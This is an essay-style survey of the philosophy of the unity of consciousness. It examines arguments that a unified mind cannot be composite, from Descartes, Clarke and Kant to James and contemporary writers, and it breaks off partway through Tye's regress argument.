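# The unity of consciousness as an argument against a mind made of parts, and whether that unity is real

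## The argument from unity and the meanings of "unity"

The unity of consciousness is the way a person's experiences at one moment seem to belong together. Philosophers have discussed it since at least the seventeenth century, and several, beginning with Descartes, have used it to argue that the mind cannot be a brain or anything else with parts. Researchers almost stopped studying the topic early in the twentieth century but returned to it in the century's last third, and some philosophers have defended the old argument again. The argument's strength depends heavily on what "unity" means, because the word covers several different relations, and a premise that looks obvious on one reading can be false or empty on another.

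The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) opens with a driver, Mary, waiting at a red light while protesters cross the road. "Goodnight Irene" is playing on the radio, the steering wheel is warm under her fingers, and she thinks that it is a good day. There is something it is like for her to see the crowd, and something it is like to hear the song. There also seems to be something it is like to see the crowd *while* hearing the song. Two experiences are *phenomenally unified* when there is something it is like to have them together.

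Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, explain why this claim is not trivial. If Mary sees a crowd and hears a song, she has both experiences, but it does not follow that having both is itself an experience. Some philosophers have taken seriously the idea of a partly unified mind, in which the song is experienced together with the crowd, and the crowd with the warmth of the wheel, but the song is not experienced together with the warmth. Each experience would have its own feel, but there would be no overall way that things were for Mary. Bayne and Chalmers suspect that such a case is incoherent, but ruling it out is still a substantial claim.

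Two states have *access unity* when their contents are available together for report, reasoning and action. Mary's experiences have it if she can, for example, remark that people are marching past to an old song, or turn the radio down to hear what they are shouting, whether or not she does either.

An experiment that George Sperling published in 1960 suggests that access unity can fail where phenomenal unity holds. Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for a quarter of a second, and then a tone told the viewer which row to report. Viewers got about 3.3 of the four letters right for any row, but only about 4.5 of the twelve when they had to report the whole grid. Bayne and Chalmers prefer to interpret this as showing that each row is available but the rows are not jointly available. Yet there is presumably something it is like to see the whole grid, whether the letters look sharp or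 hazy. They concede that the viewer might have access to the whole grid for an instant and lose it while reporting. But a mind with such a bottleneck still seems possible, and that possibility is enough to distinguish the two kinds of unity. Philosophers usually illustrate the opposite case with a zombie, a duplicate of Mary that talks and drives exactly as she does but has no experience, and so would have access unity without phenomenal unity.

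Unity can also mean the *binding* of features into one object. Mary sees the car in front of her as a single thing with a colour, a shape and a motion. She does not take the music of the song and the warmth of the wheel for features of one thing, so her experiences of them are not bound, but they can still be phenomenally unified. Two experiences of the same object can also be phenomenally unified without being bound, as when a person sees a car but, because of odd acoustics, hears its engine as a noise from behind. Binding in the sense of access can also occur without any experience. A brain that registers colour in one area and shape in another has to match them correctly for the person to report a red square and a blue circle rather than a blue square and a red circle. Explaining how the brain does this would leave open why the person experiences a red square.

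Mary's experiences have the unity of *belonging to one subject* because they are all hers. This unity holds by definition, so it proves nothing alone. The *unity thesis*, which is disputed, is that all the experiences a subject has at one time are necessarily phenomenally unified. Bayne and Chalmers find the thesis plausible without being certain of it, while its critics point to patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Conversely, Roelofs argues that experiences of different subjects could be phenomenally unified, though probably only where the subjects overlap, because they share parts or because one is a part of the other.

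*Simplicity* means having no parts, and it could belong to the experience or to the thing that has the experience. William James thought that somebody in Mary's position has a single experience with a complicated content, and that it is a mistake to count a visual experience and an auditory one within it. Whether the experience is simple is a separate question from whether its subject is. A brain with billions of cells might have one undivided experience, and a partless soul might have experiences that are not together. In a chapter of Koons and Bealer's *The Waning of Materialism* (2010), William Hasker considers a case of the second kind, in which different subsystems of one brain activate a single soul in two conflicting ways at once. He is unsure whether the idea is coherent, but if it is, a soul's simplicity does not guarantee the unity that philosophers have used it to explain.

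### The togetherness argument

The older and more ambitious of two arguments from unity runs as follows.

1. At a single moment a person has many experiences together; they are phenomenally unified.
2. No composite, that is, no thing made of parts, could have many experiences together.
3. So the subject of these experiences is not a composite.
4. The brain is a composite, and so is the whole body.
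5. So the subject is neither the brain nor the body.

Premise 1 rests on introspection, since Mary can seemingly confirm it just by attending to her own case. Premise 2 is a claim about what composites can or cannot do, which nobody can learn through introspection.

Hasker, in an argument for the second premise that goes back to Leibniz, asks how an experience could be spread over the parts of a brain. Mary's view of the street contains far more information than one neuron can encode, so no single neuron has the whole view. If the view is instead divided among very many neurons, each has only a small piece and none has the whole, although Mary plainly does. The natural answer is that the brain as a whole is aware of it. Hasker replies that the working of a complex object consists in the coordinated working of its parts, so "the brain as a whole" refers to nothing further that could be aware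 of anything. The argument depends on this reply, because without it the reasoning shows only that no *part* of the brain sees the street, and hardly anyone believed that a part did.

In *You are Simple*, Barnett supports premise 2 differently, by observing that a pair of people never feels anything beyond what each of them feels. Barnett admits that the argument "has escape routes" and does not expect it to persuade a confident materialist, who holds that the mind is wholly physical.

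The introspective premise requires only that one person, at one moment, sees a crowd and hears a song together. It does not require the unity thesis, which covers every subject at every moment, so one patient with a divided consciousness would refute it. Hasker insists on this point, and accepts that some neurological patients probably have more than one centre of consciousness.

The argument fails unless "unity" means *phenomenal* unity throughout. If it means access unity, premise 2 is false, because an ordinary computer has many parts and can still combine two stored facts and print the result. If it means only that experiences belong to one subject, it is too weak to exclude anything. Matching colours to shapes is, as Hasker says, an engineering problem, and neuroscientists can expect to find an engineering solution. And if "unified" in premise 1 already means that the subject has no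 parts, the premise asserts the conclusion, and Mary could no longer find out that it is true by attending to the song and the crowd.

### The seamlessness argument

Another argument starts from how a single thing looks. Mary sees the red of the traffic light as an even glow with no gaps.

1. The red that Mary experiences is continuous, without gaps or grain.
2. Every state of the brain consists in the activity of discrete parts.
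3. If Mary's experience were a state of her brain, it would have the grain of that state.
4. So her experience is not a state of her brain.

Premise 1 again comes from introspection, and premise 2 comes from physiology. Premise 3 is the claim about composites, that nothing made of many separate events could be as smooth as the red appears to be.

This is known in the literature as the "grain problem", which Lockwood (1993) credits to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Roelofs (2020) quotes a version from Grover Maxwell, who asked in 1978 how a smooth expanse of red could involve anything so discontinuous as exchanges among large numbers of electrons or ions. Lockwood asks the same about hearing, where the physical basis is a messy pattern of electrical changes in billions of neurons, yet we hear none of the mess. Maxwell and Lockwood both wanted to identify experiences with brain states,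 so for them the grain was a difficulty to overcome. In Lockwood's statement, the puzzle arises if introspection shows us states of the brain as they are in themselves, and premise 3 draws most of its force from that condition.

The two arguments are independent. If the traffic light flickered and looked grainy, Mary could still see it together with hearing the song, so premise 1 of the togetherness argument would still hold. A creature whose whole mental life was one even expanse of red would be enough for the seamlessness argument, even though it had no second experience for the red to be together with. The conclusions also differ, since one is about the subject who has experiences and the other is about the experiences themselves.

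### Content and vehicle

The sentence "The wheel is round" is about a round thing, but the sentence itself is a row of letters and isn't round. Roundness is part of the sentence's *content*, which is what it presents. The row of letters is the *vehicle* that carries this content. The same distinction applies to the mind. Egan (2013) describes a representational vehicle as a physical state or structure with causal powers. In Mary's case, the vehicles would be states of her brain or processes in it.

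Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, warns against assuming that what is true of a content must be true of its vehicle, or the other way round. Premise 3 of the seamlessness argument looks like an instance of that assumption. If the evenness of the red belongs to what Mary's experience presents, her brain can present an even red through scattered, uneven activity, much as a row of separate letters can describe an unbroken line. Hurley adds that a vehicle need not be in one place. Relations between events all over the brain can carry a content without any single cell or module monitoring them.

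The distinction between contents and vehicles has a less clear effect on the togetherness argument. Hurley (1994), in *Unity and Objectivity*, compares two situations. In one, a speaker sees a listener's face and hears her own voice. In the other, the speaker sees the face and the listener hears the voice. Face and voice are experienced in both situations, but they are experienced together only in the first. So a list of what is experienced does not seem to determine whether it is experienced together. One can answer that the first situation has an extra content, face-*and*-voice. The philosopher Michael Tye has analysed unity in roughly this way, as the inclusion of many contents in one encompassing content. If that is right, the distinction applies to both arguments. If togetherness is instead a relation between the experiences themselves, pointing out that contents and vehicles differ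 will not be enough to answer the togetherness argument.

### Three ways to resist

One reply is to reject the introspective premises and deny that experience is unified. Bayne and Chalmers cite Daniel Dennett as holding that much of the apparent unity of consciousness is an illusion, and other critics suspect that introspection creates the unity it seems to find. Anyone who gives this reply must explain why experience seems unified to nearly everyone who considers the matter. To answer the togetherness argument, they must also deny that any two experiences are ever had together, because a single case is enough for premise 1. The denial may also undermine other views. Hurley allows in her lecture that scepticism about unity may be correct, but points out that some well-known sceptical positions take unity for granted. Derek Parfit, who doubted that personal identity over time is as deep a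 fact as we suppose, thought that unity at a time needed no deep explanation.

One response is that a composite can have unified states. Hasker calls this response holism and thinks a materialist is pretty well forced to adopt it. On this view, a brain has unified experiences as a whole, although none of its parts does. A holist must either explain which arrangements of parts have this power, and why two people in conversation lack it, or accept the power as a brute fact. Holism also conflicts with some intuitions. In an earlier paper, Barnett argues that our naive conception of a conscious being requires it to be simple, that is, to have no parts. A holist can grant this and hold that other evidence outweighs it, but on Barnett's account the holist must then also stop treating as evidence every intuition that depends on this requirement.

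**One reply is to deny that features of content must be features of the vehicle.** This reply accepts that experience appears even but rejects premise 3 of the seamlessness argument. It gives up Lockwood's condition, and with it the attractive idea that in introspection, at least, we meet something as it really is. Mary's brain represents the red as smooth but need not be smooth itself. The denial helps against the togetherness argument only when combined with an account, such as Tye's, on which togetherness is itself a matter of content.

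### What the conclusion would establish

If the togetherness argument succeeds, it shows only that the subject is not a composite, which fits several positive views. The best known is that the subject is a soul. Spackman (2013) defines the general position, substance dualism, as the view that the mind or person is a non-material substance, and contrasts it with property dualism, which people often combine with the belief that all substances are physical. If no composite can have experiences together, that kind of property dualism would not help, because a brain with non-physical properties is still a composite.

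A subject without parts might also be physical, such as a single elementary particle. Barnett sets this possibility aside, claiming that the argument goes against materialism "granted that we are not simple physical particles". Hasker's conclusion is in one respect weaker than the claim that the subject is simple. He holds that the subject must function as a whole rather than as a system of parts, which a soul could do even if it were extended in space. He also believes that a working brain and nervous system produce this soul.

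The seamlessness argument has a weaker conclusion, that an experience is not a state of the brain. This leaves open whether the subject has parts, and a property dualist could accept it without believing in souls. Those who share Lockwood's starting point, that experiences are brain states, would draw an even weaker conclusion, that physiological descriptions of cells and electrical potentials leave out something about what those states are like.

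## The thinker without parts: Descartes, Clarke and Kant

Descartes's argument that the mind has no parts takes up about half a page of the Sixth Meditation, the last of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). He had already given his main proof that mind and body are distinct, but he thought this shorter argument would have convinced him on its own. It has four steps.

1. When Descartes considers himself only as a thinking thing, he can distinguish no parts in himself.
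2. So his mind has no parts.
3. Every body has parts, since he can divide any extended thing in thought.
4. So his mind is not a body.

He adds two observations in support of step 2. If he lost a foot or an arm, his mind would lose nothing. And although he wills, understands and senses, these faculties are not parts of him, because "it is one and the same mind" that does all of this. Chamberlain (2024), in *The Duchess of Disunity*, reads the second remark as a denial that the mind contains several subjects, one that wills and another that sees. Neither observation gives step 2 much support. The first shows only that a foot or an arm is not part of the mind, and doesn't show the same of the brain. As for the second, a single mind could do all these things and still have parts, just as a single hand with fingers can grip, point and feel.

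The argument therefore depends on inferring that the mind has no parts from the fact that we find none. But people cannot feel that their hands consist of cells, however closely they attend to them. Failing to find parts is evidence that there are none only if the searcher would have noticed them. Descartes thought this condition was met, because he held that nothing can be in the mind of which it is wholly unaware. Anyone who thinks that the mind is the brain will reject that assumption, because introspection does not reveal neurons. Antoine Arnauld raised a similar objection to Descartes's main proof at the time. He pointed out that a student can be certain that a triangle is right-angled while doubting Pythagoras's theorem, and the triangle still has the property that the student doubts.

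Descartes's evidence is also weaker for the mind than for the body. He counts a body as divisible because he can divide it in thought, and the mind as indivisible because he can't. His success with the body gives him some reason to believe that it can be divided, but his failure with the mind may reflect only how little of his mind he can observe.

None of these four steps is about having many experiences together, so this is not yet the togetherness argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the unity of consciousness, Descartes seems to rely on a stronger kind of unity, in which a consciousness has no conscious states as parts. Mary, the driver at the red light, can confirm by introspection that her experiences occur together, but not that she has no parts.

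### Cavendish's argument from conflict

Margaret Cavendish (1623–1673), an English philosopher who held that everything in nature is material, looked into her own mind and found it divided. She describes new thoughts that "caused a war in my mind" by opposing her earlier opinions. Her main example is a person who loves and hates somebody at the same time. Chamberlain reconstructs her argument roughly as follows.

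1. A person can love and hate the same thing at the same time.
2. Love and hate are states of the mind itself.
3. Contrary states cannot belong to one undivided subject.
4. So the mind has parts.
5. Whatever has parts is material.
6. So the mind is material.

Descartes had already rejected premise 1. In *The Passions of the Soul* (1649) he explains inner conflict as a struggle between soul and body, which push a small gland in the middle of the brain in opposite directions. He thinks that when the soul seems divided against itself, it is really alternating between wanting and not wanting, so fast that the two seem simultaneous. This may be true of some cases, and introspection is probably too coarse to tell. But the explanation raises a problem for Descartes because, as Chamberlain notes, a mind that mistakes successive states for simultaneous ones is not transparent to itself. People who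 can make that mistake might also mistake a mind with parts for one without.

Premise 2 is easier to defend than it looks. Chamberlain suggests that Cavendish assigns love and hate to the rational mind because they respond to reasons. Unlike hunger, love can change when a man reconsiders whether a woman deserves it.

Premise 3 is weaker. Cavendish allowed that nobody loves and hates a person for the same feature. A man may love a woman for her wit and hate her for her bad qualities. Chamberlain replies that both feelings are about her, and that they incline the man towards incompatible actions, since he cannot keep company with her wit and avoid the rest of her. That is true, but incompatible inclinations do not require separate subjects. Two ropes can pull one pebble in opposite directions, even if the pebble is a single point. The pebble cannot move both ways at once, but the man does not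 both stay and leave either.

Premise 5 works against only some opponents. Descartes accepted it, since he thought that an immaterial thing could not have parts in any sense. If he had to admit real conflict within the mind, he would have to admit that the mind is material. Henry More, the Cambridge philosopher whom Cavendish was answering, could accept the conflict without difficulty. He believed that souls are extended in space, and he used similar cases to prove it, such as the soul feeling fear in the heart and stomach while wishing, in the head, to be free of it. For More, a soul differs from a body because its parts cannot be separated. Cavendish answered that they do separate when they conflict. Chamberlain develops this into the view that the parts of a mind form one mind by working towards a common end, so a man whose love and hatred have opposite ends literally has a divided mind.

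That answer threatens the evidence for the argument. A person feels torn only if he has both feelings together. If the love and the hatred belonged to two separate minds, nobody would feel torn, just as nobody feels torn when one voter loves the mayor and another hates him. Chamberlain sees the problem and suggests either that one human being has two minds or that unity and division come in degrees. But it is hard to see who would feel the conflict if the man had two minds, and if his mind is only partly divided, both the conflict and phenomenal unity remain. Cavendish therefore gives a good reason to doubt that introspection reveals a mind without parts, but no reason to deny that people have experiences together.

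### Plotinus, More and Leibniz's mill

In his Sixth Meditation argument, Descartes does not explain why a thing with parts could not think. Plotinus, the third-century Platonist, had already offered an explanation. According to Raza's *Plotinus' Self-Reflexivity Argument Against Materialism*, he held that a body has at most a spatial unity, so its activity consists only of the separate activities of its parts.

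Henry More adopted a three-way choice from Plotinus, which Chamberlain sets out in detail in *What Is It Like to Be a Material Thing?* Suppose that a person sees a face, and that seeing is a motion in some bodily organ where the senses meet. Either one point of the organ receives the whole image, or every point receives the whole image, or different points receive different pieces of it. More thought that a point was too small to receive so varied an image, which would rule out the first two options. On the third, one point sees an eye and another sees the nose, but nothing sees the whole face. Hasker's argument about neurons is much the same.

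Cavendish replied that every part can perceive the complete face, because the parts of a person's thinking matter inform one another until they all perceive alike. But there would then be a great many perceivers where there seemed to be one.

Leibniz gave the most famous illustration in section 17 of his *Monadology* (1714). He imagines a machine built to think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a visitor can walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another, and nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception must belong to a simple substance, not to a composite or a machine. The thought experiment poses a serious challenge, because a visitor to a real mill *could* work out from the wheels and stones how it grinds corn. But Leibniz's conclusion does not follow, since a visitor to a thing without parts would find nothing to inspect,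 and so no better explanation of perception.

### Clarke and Collins on whether matter can think

The longest early debate about composites and consciousness began in 1706, when the biblical scholar Henry Dodwell claimed that the soul perishes at death unless God intervenes. Samuel Clarke (1675–1729), a clergyman and philosopher close to Newton, published an open letter against him. Anthony Collins (1676–1729), a free-thinker who had been a friend of John Locke, then published one against Clarke. Clarke wrote four *Defences* and Collins three more replies, and the exchange ended with Clarke's fourth *Defence* in 1708. They were arguing in part about Locke's 1690 remark that, for all we know, God has given some suitably arranged matter the power to think.

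Clarke starts from the claim that matter always consists of distinct parts. If every particle were conscious, a body would contain innumerable consciousnesses. If consciousness is not essential to particles, no arrangement of them can be "an individual conscious being". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anthony Collins* (2003) quotes a passage in which Clarke asks the reader to imagine three hundred particles, each a mile from the next. Nobody would take them for a single conscious being. Clarke says they would be exactly as distinct if they were brought together until they touched, and he asks how arranging them could make them one.

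Rozemond (2008), in *The Achilles Argument and the Nature of Matter in the Clarke-Collins Correspondence*, points out that Clarke and Collins both took bodies to consist of actually distinct parts. They disagreed about whether consciousness needs a subject with more unity than that. Collins gave the example of a rose, whose particles together have the power to produce a sweet smell in us, though no particle has that power by itself.

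Clarke answered with a classification that he thought covered every quality anyone ascribes to a material system.

- **Real qualities**, such as magnitude and motion, do belong to the system. In matter they are always sums of the same qualities in the parts, as the height of a wall is the sum of the heights of its bricks and mortar.
- **Effects in something else**, such as heat, light, taste and sound, belong to the being in which the system produces them.
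- **Mere names**, such as magnetism, electrical attraction and gravity, stand for the effects of moving streams of matter. They are not qualities of anything.

Clarke argues that consciousness is obviously a real quality of the thinker, not an effect the thinker produces in someone else or a mere name. He reasons that if it belonged to a brain, it would have to be the sum of smaller consciousnesses in the brain's parts, but a person's consciousness is too unified to be a sum. Clarke concludes that it is an "individual power", which only an individual being can have. He thus puts consciousness in the same class as magnitude but exempts it from the rule that a whole's magnitude is the sum of its parts' magnitudes.

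Collins first objected to the list. In a passage from his 1707 *Reply*, reprinted by Barham and Keck in *Does Matter Think?*, he calls Clarke's reasoning an argument from ignorance. Clarke, he says, infers that matter has no power that is not a sum of similar powers because he knows of none, when he would have to show that there *can* be none. Different particles might have different powers that combine into a power unlike any of them, as those of the parts of a clock do. Collins also argued that an eye's power is not in its parts in the way that magnitude is. However finely matter is divided, the pieces still have magnitude, but a change to the least part of an eye can stop the eye from contributing to sight at all.

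Clarke replied that the sweetness of a rose is in the person who smells it. Collins complained, fairly, that he had meant the organisation of the rose that causes the smell, not the smell itself. Clarke classed the eye's power as a mere name, though he wavered about this. As the letters went on, he had to class more and more qualities as mere names.

These replies rested on a principle about causation. According to Rozemond (2009), in *Can Matter Think?*, Clarke thought that a composite's real qualities must be of the same kind as the qualities of its parts, because otherwise the effect would contain something that was nowhere in its cause and so had come from nothing.

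Collins partly accepted the principle, and scholars disagree about how much he conceded. He distinguished general kinds of quality, such as figure and motion, from their species, such as roundness. A round body can consist of parts that are not round, but the parts must have some figure. By the same reasoning, consciousness would have to be a species of something that particles already have, and Collins suggested that it is a kind of motion. Rozemond regards this as a decisive concession followed by an unattractive theory. The encyclopedia's entry on Collins calls the outcome a stand-off, because Collins also held, following Locke, that an omnipotent God can make an exception to the principle. But this exception would weaken his position, because if God has to give matter a new kind of power, the power does not come from organisation alone, and roses, clocks and eyes are no longer good models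 for it.

### Who was right about which properties

Clarke is right about quantities such as weight. A wall weighs as much as its bricks and mortar, however the builder arranges them. He is wrong that gravity and magnetism are mere names. Magnetism even partly fits his own model of a real quality, because the atoms of an iron bar are themselves tiny magnets and the bar's magnetism is their sum. But that sum also depends on the atoms' arrangement, since they can add up or cancel out depending on which way they point.

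Collins is right about clocks and eyes. A clock's power to keep time affects what happens, and it disappears when someone spreads the same wheels out on a table. Clarke would have to say that nothing real has disappeared. His rule that every real quality of a material whole is a sum of the same quality in its parts is therefore false, and his proof fails because it relies on that rule.

Collins's examples do not refute the weaker principle, that a whole's qualities must be of the same general *kind* as those of its parts. A clock has shapes and motions, as its wheels do, and somebody who knew the shape of every wheel and the force of the spring could work out how the hands would turn. But the shapes and motions of particles do not let anyone work out in the same way that there is something it is like to be the whole they form. Clarke's suspicion that consciousness differs from Collins's examples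 is therefore reasonable, though he has not proved the weaker principle either. Rozemond notes that Collins could have avoided Clarke's conclusion by rejecting his constraints on causes altogether, a move that Hume's account of causation later made possible.

Access unity is like the clock in this respect, but phenomenal unity may not be. Still, Collins showed that Clarke's proof was inconclusive, which was all he had set out to do.

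Clarke also created a problem for himself by refusing to rule out that souls are extended. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Clarke* (2003) explains, he believed that nothing can pull the parts of space apart, and that a soul might be extended and indivisible in the same way. But a soul spread through Mary's head would have a left side and a right side. If the left side registered the song and the right side the crowd, we could ask how she came to experience them together, just as we can about her brain. Clarke could answer that the two sides cannot separate, but that does not seem to help, because the question is what joins her experiences now, not whether their subject could later be divided.

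### Kant's "Achilles"

Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), examined the argument as part of rational psychology, his name for the attempt to learn about the soul from the thought "I think" alone. He called its inferences *paralogisms*, meaning arguments with a faulty form that we are tempted to accept because of the nature of reason itself. The second is the argument for the soul's simplicity, which he named the "Achilles" of the group, after the greatest Greek warrior at Troy. He says it is more than a sophistical trick and seems to withstand even the closest scrutiny. He states it roughly as follows.

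1. Whatever a composite does is a collection of the actions of its parts.
2. Outward effects can come about in this way, as when the motion of a body is the combined motion of all its parts.
3. If a composite had a thought, each part would have a part of the thought, and only all the parts together would have the whole.
4. But representations distributed among different beings never make up a whole thought.
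5. So only a simple substance can think.

Kant illustrates the fourth step with a verse. If ten beings each think one word of a ten-word line, nobody has thought the line. William James later gave a more famous version of the example, with twelve men and a twelve-word sentence.

Kant then isolates the proposition on which the proof depends: many representations can form a single thought only if an absolutely unified subject contains them. He argues that this does not follow from the concept of a thought. A thought that consists of many representations has a *collective* unity, and as far as the concept goes, several substances acting together could produce it, as the parts of a body together produce its motion. On Kant's theory of knowledge, reason cannot establish the proposition from concepts alone in any other way. Experience cannot establish it either, because it never shows that something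 *must* be so, and nobody encounters anything absolutely simple in experience.

Both sides use the example of a moving body. A defender of the Achilles sets it aside because motion is an outward effect and thought an inner one. Kant can grant that difference and still deny that anyone has shown that parts cannot jointly produce an inner effect. The verse shows only that distributing the words among thinkers is not enough to produce a thought of the line. Some relation between the thinkers might be enough, but the example does not test this. Its ten beings have nothing to do with one another, whereas the parts of a moving body hold together. Clarke's scattered particles are weak evidence for the same reason, although he went on to ask what would change if they touched. His question is still a fair one, and Kant does not answer it. Kant describes no composite that thinks, and he does not need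 one, because he is attacking the claim that a thinker cannot have parts.

Kant does explain why the claim is so tempting. We can imagine another thinking being only by putting ourselves in its place. We can imagine dividing a thought among many subjects, but we cannot divide the "I" that each of us uses to think "I think". We then mistake the indivisibility of this "I" for a discovery about thinkers. In Kant's view, the "I" is simple only because it is empty, since it picks out a thinker without describing it. A map can similarly mark a city with a single dot, even though the city has many parts. So "the simplicity of the representation of a subject" does not amount to knowledge that the subject is simple. This also explains why Descartes reported finding no parts in himself, since someone who thinks of himself only as "the thing that thinks" will find none if that description includes none.

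*Why There Can Be No Future Achilles* (Kannisto, 2017) argues that one error underlies all the paralogisms, and finds it in a general syllogism that Kant added in the second edition of the *Critique*. The syllogism's premises are that what we can think of only as a subject can exist only as a subject, and that we can think of a thinking being only as a subject. Kannisto accepts both premises, but shows that they imply only that, necessarily, either the thinking being does not exist or we think of it as a subject. To conclude anything about a real soul, we would have to add that it exists. A reader may object that his own existence is hardly in doubt. Kant, as Kannisto interprets him, replies that a person observes only how he appears to himself, not the self as it is. Unlike Kant's objection about collective unity, this reply depends on his wider theory of knowledge.

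The wider theory also supports the objection that proving the soul simple would be useless. People want the soul to be simple so that it will differ from matter and not fall apart as bodies do. But Kant holds that matter is only the way something unknown appears to our senses. That unknown thing may itself be simple, and it may even think. In that case we could say, as people ordinarily do, that human beings think, rather than that only souls do. Kant admits that if matter were a thing in itself, a simple soul would be entirely different from it. Most materialists believe that matter is a thing in itself, so they cannot use this objection.

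### What Kant refutes and what he keeps

Kant shows that we cannot derive the simplicity of the thinker from the concept of a thought, or from the fact that each of us says "I". The second premise of the togetherness argument, that no composite could have many experiences together, is therefore not a truth of reason.

Kant accepts that many representations come together in one thought, and he builds on this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on unity, he argues that we can tie our experiences together into one consciousness of the world only if we can apply certain basic concepts to them, and that this entitles us to use those concepts. He also accepts the sentence "I am simple", as long as it means only that the "I" in "I think" contains no multiplicity. He never claims that the thinker *is* composite. He holds that we do not know what underlies our thoughts, so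 a materialist who cites him for the conclusion that brains think goes beyond what he claims.

His objection also allows a philosopher to propose simplicity as the best explanation of why experiences occur together, without claiming that a composite thinker is impossible. That philosopher would need evidence about what composites can and cannot do, and an account of how a thing without parts brings many experiences together. Neither Descartes nor Clarke explained how it does so.

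## Groups of people with no shared mind: James and Barnett

Anyone who argues that simplicity best explains unity needs evidence about what composites can and cannot do. Groups of people seem to provide some, since their members are certainly conscious, yet a group does not seem to have any experience of its own. William James concluded from this observation that an experience does not consist of smaller experiences, while David Barnett concluded that a conscious being has no parts of any kind.

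### The twelve men and the twenty-seventh fact

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James attacked the theory of "mind-stuff", which takes mental states to be compounds of much smaller ones. The theory appealed to believers in evolution. If a brain is only old atoms in a new arrangement, it would be strange for consciousness to appear from nowhere partway through evolution. So perhaps each atom had a speck of consciousness from the start, and the specks combined as the atoms did. James took this argument seriously, and agreed that even a very faint first consciousness would be something new that needed explaining. But he denied that the specks could combine.

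Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher of evolution, believed that musical tones showed many tiny feelings combining into one. A listener hears taps as separate noises when they come no faster than about sixteen a second, and as one continuous tone when they come faster. James replied that the combining could just as well take place in the nerves, before there is any feeling. A frog's muscle twitches once for each electric shock if the shocks come slowly, but holds a single steady contraction if they come fast. In the same way, thousands of vibrations might set off one slow process in the brain, and the tone might go with that process as a whole.

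James's main objection was that feelings could not combine even in principle. If we pack a hundred feelings together, each remains what it was, with no awareness of the other ninety-nine. If a consciousness of the whole group then arose, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, and nobody could have deduced it from the hundred. James illustrated this with twelve men, each thinking of one word of a twelve-word sentence, much as Kant had used a line of verse. However close together the men stand and however hard they concentrate, there will be no consciousness of the whole sentence anywhere. James added that we speak of public opinion and the spirit of the age without supposing that the public has a mind besides those of its members.

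James compared the mind-stuff theory to a mistake in algebra. The squares of *a* and *b* do not add up to the square of *a + b*, which also contains 2*ab*. Similarly, an idea of *a* and an idea of *b* do not add up to an idea of the two together. In *The Compounding of Consciousness*, a lecture given in 1908 and published in 1909, James restated his old view using the alphabet. Twenty-six awarenesses, each of a single letter, are not the same as one awareness of all the letters together. He had thought it safer to treat the awareness of the alphabet as a "twenty-seventh fact", not as the sum of the other twenty-six. It is an awareness of the same letters, but the brain produces it under different conditions and *instead* of the simpler awarenesses.

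James relied on a general principle that things combine only by acting on something else. Muscle fibres, in his view, pull together only because they are attached to the same tendon. Hydrogen and oxygen make water only in the sense that atoms in that position have new effects on skin, sugar and fire. A statue is just particles of marble that a spectator sees as one thing. This principle is hard to accept. Unlike the twelve men, who do nothing to one another, the atoms in a water molecule hold one another in place whether or not any skin or sugar is nearby, so they do something together without acting on a third thing.

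### What is it that fails to combine?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on unity distinguishes two readings of the example. On the first, *experiences* cannot combine and still exist as distinct experiences, so when two seem to merge, a new one has replaced them both. On the second, *subjects* cannot combine, so the thoughts of twelve thinkers stay separate because the twelve do not form a thirteenth thinker.

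The twelve men are much better evidence about whether subjects combine than about whether experiences do. Each thought is in a different head, so the example cannot show whether the thoughts stay apart because they are separate thoughts or because they have separate thinkers. To find out, we would have to look at several experiences of one person, and those do seem to combine. Mary, the driver at the red light, has the experiences of hearing the song and seeing the crowd together.

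James had a separate reason for thinking that experiences cannot combine. He held that an experience is exactly as it feels. The awareness of the alphabet does not feel like the awareness of *A* alone, or of *B* alone, so he concluded that it cannot simply be those awarenesses. But someone who believes that experiences have parts need not say that the whole feels like any one of them. A chord does not sound like any of its notes, yet a listener may still hear the notes in it. On this view, the whole experience is the twenty-six awarenesses standing in some relation, which a plain list of them leaves out. James could still ask what relation could join experiences and keep them distinct. One suggestion, reported in the encyclopedia, is that phenomenal unity is that relation, and James's example gives no independent reason to rule this out.

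### Does a unified experience have experiences as parts?

James himself concluded that Mary has a single experience, with no others inside it. In his view, one large brain process goes with one experience, and neither has to be built from smaller feelings.

The philosophers Tim Bayne and Barry Dainton both think that Mary has many experiences at once, but they disagree about what unifies them. For Bayne, her experiences belong together because they are parts of one total experience. For Dainton, they are unified by a relation between them, which he calls co-consciousness and thinks cannot be analysed further. Bayne has to add that the whole must itself be an experience, because it is easy to find a whole that contains any two things, even one person's experience of a smell and another person's experience of a noise. It is then unclear how much his account explains, because our grasp of a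 "total experience" may just be our grasp of phenomenal unity. The philosopher Christopher Hill also says that he cannot find such an all-inclusive experience in himself, however hard he tries, though Bayne disputes this. Hill's objection to Dainton is that we should accept an unanalysable relation only if it explains more than its rivals do.

One reason to think that an experience has parts is that they seem to come and go separately. Bayne and Chalmers point out that a person who sees a red book while birds sing could have seen the book without hearing the birds. James's 1908 lecture gives an even better example, in which someone listening to a speaker ignores the feel of his clothes, then shifts his attention and feels them while still hearing the voice. The sensation seems to have been there already and to have joined the voice without changing. But on the view James held in 1890, a new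 experience of both the voice and the clothes has replaced the experience of the voice. Introspection is poorly suited to deciding between these descriptions, because an experience that persists would feel the same as an exact replacement for it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Tye has argued that the belief in parts leads to an infinite regress.

1. Suppose that Mary's total experience has several experiences as parts, and that a relation of phenomenal unity, R₁, holds between them.
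2. R₁ makes a difference to what it is like to be Mary.
3. Whatever makes such a difference is itself an experience, so R₁ is an experience.
4. R₁ must then be unified with the other experiences, which takes a further relation, R₂.
5. By the same reasoning R₂ is an experience too, and needs an R₃, and so on without end.

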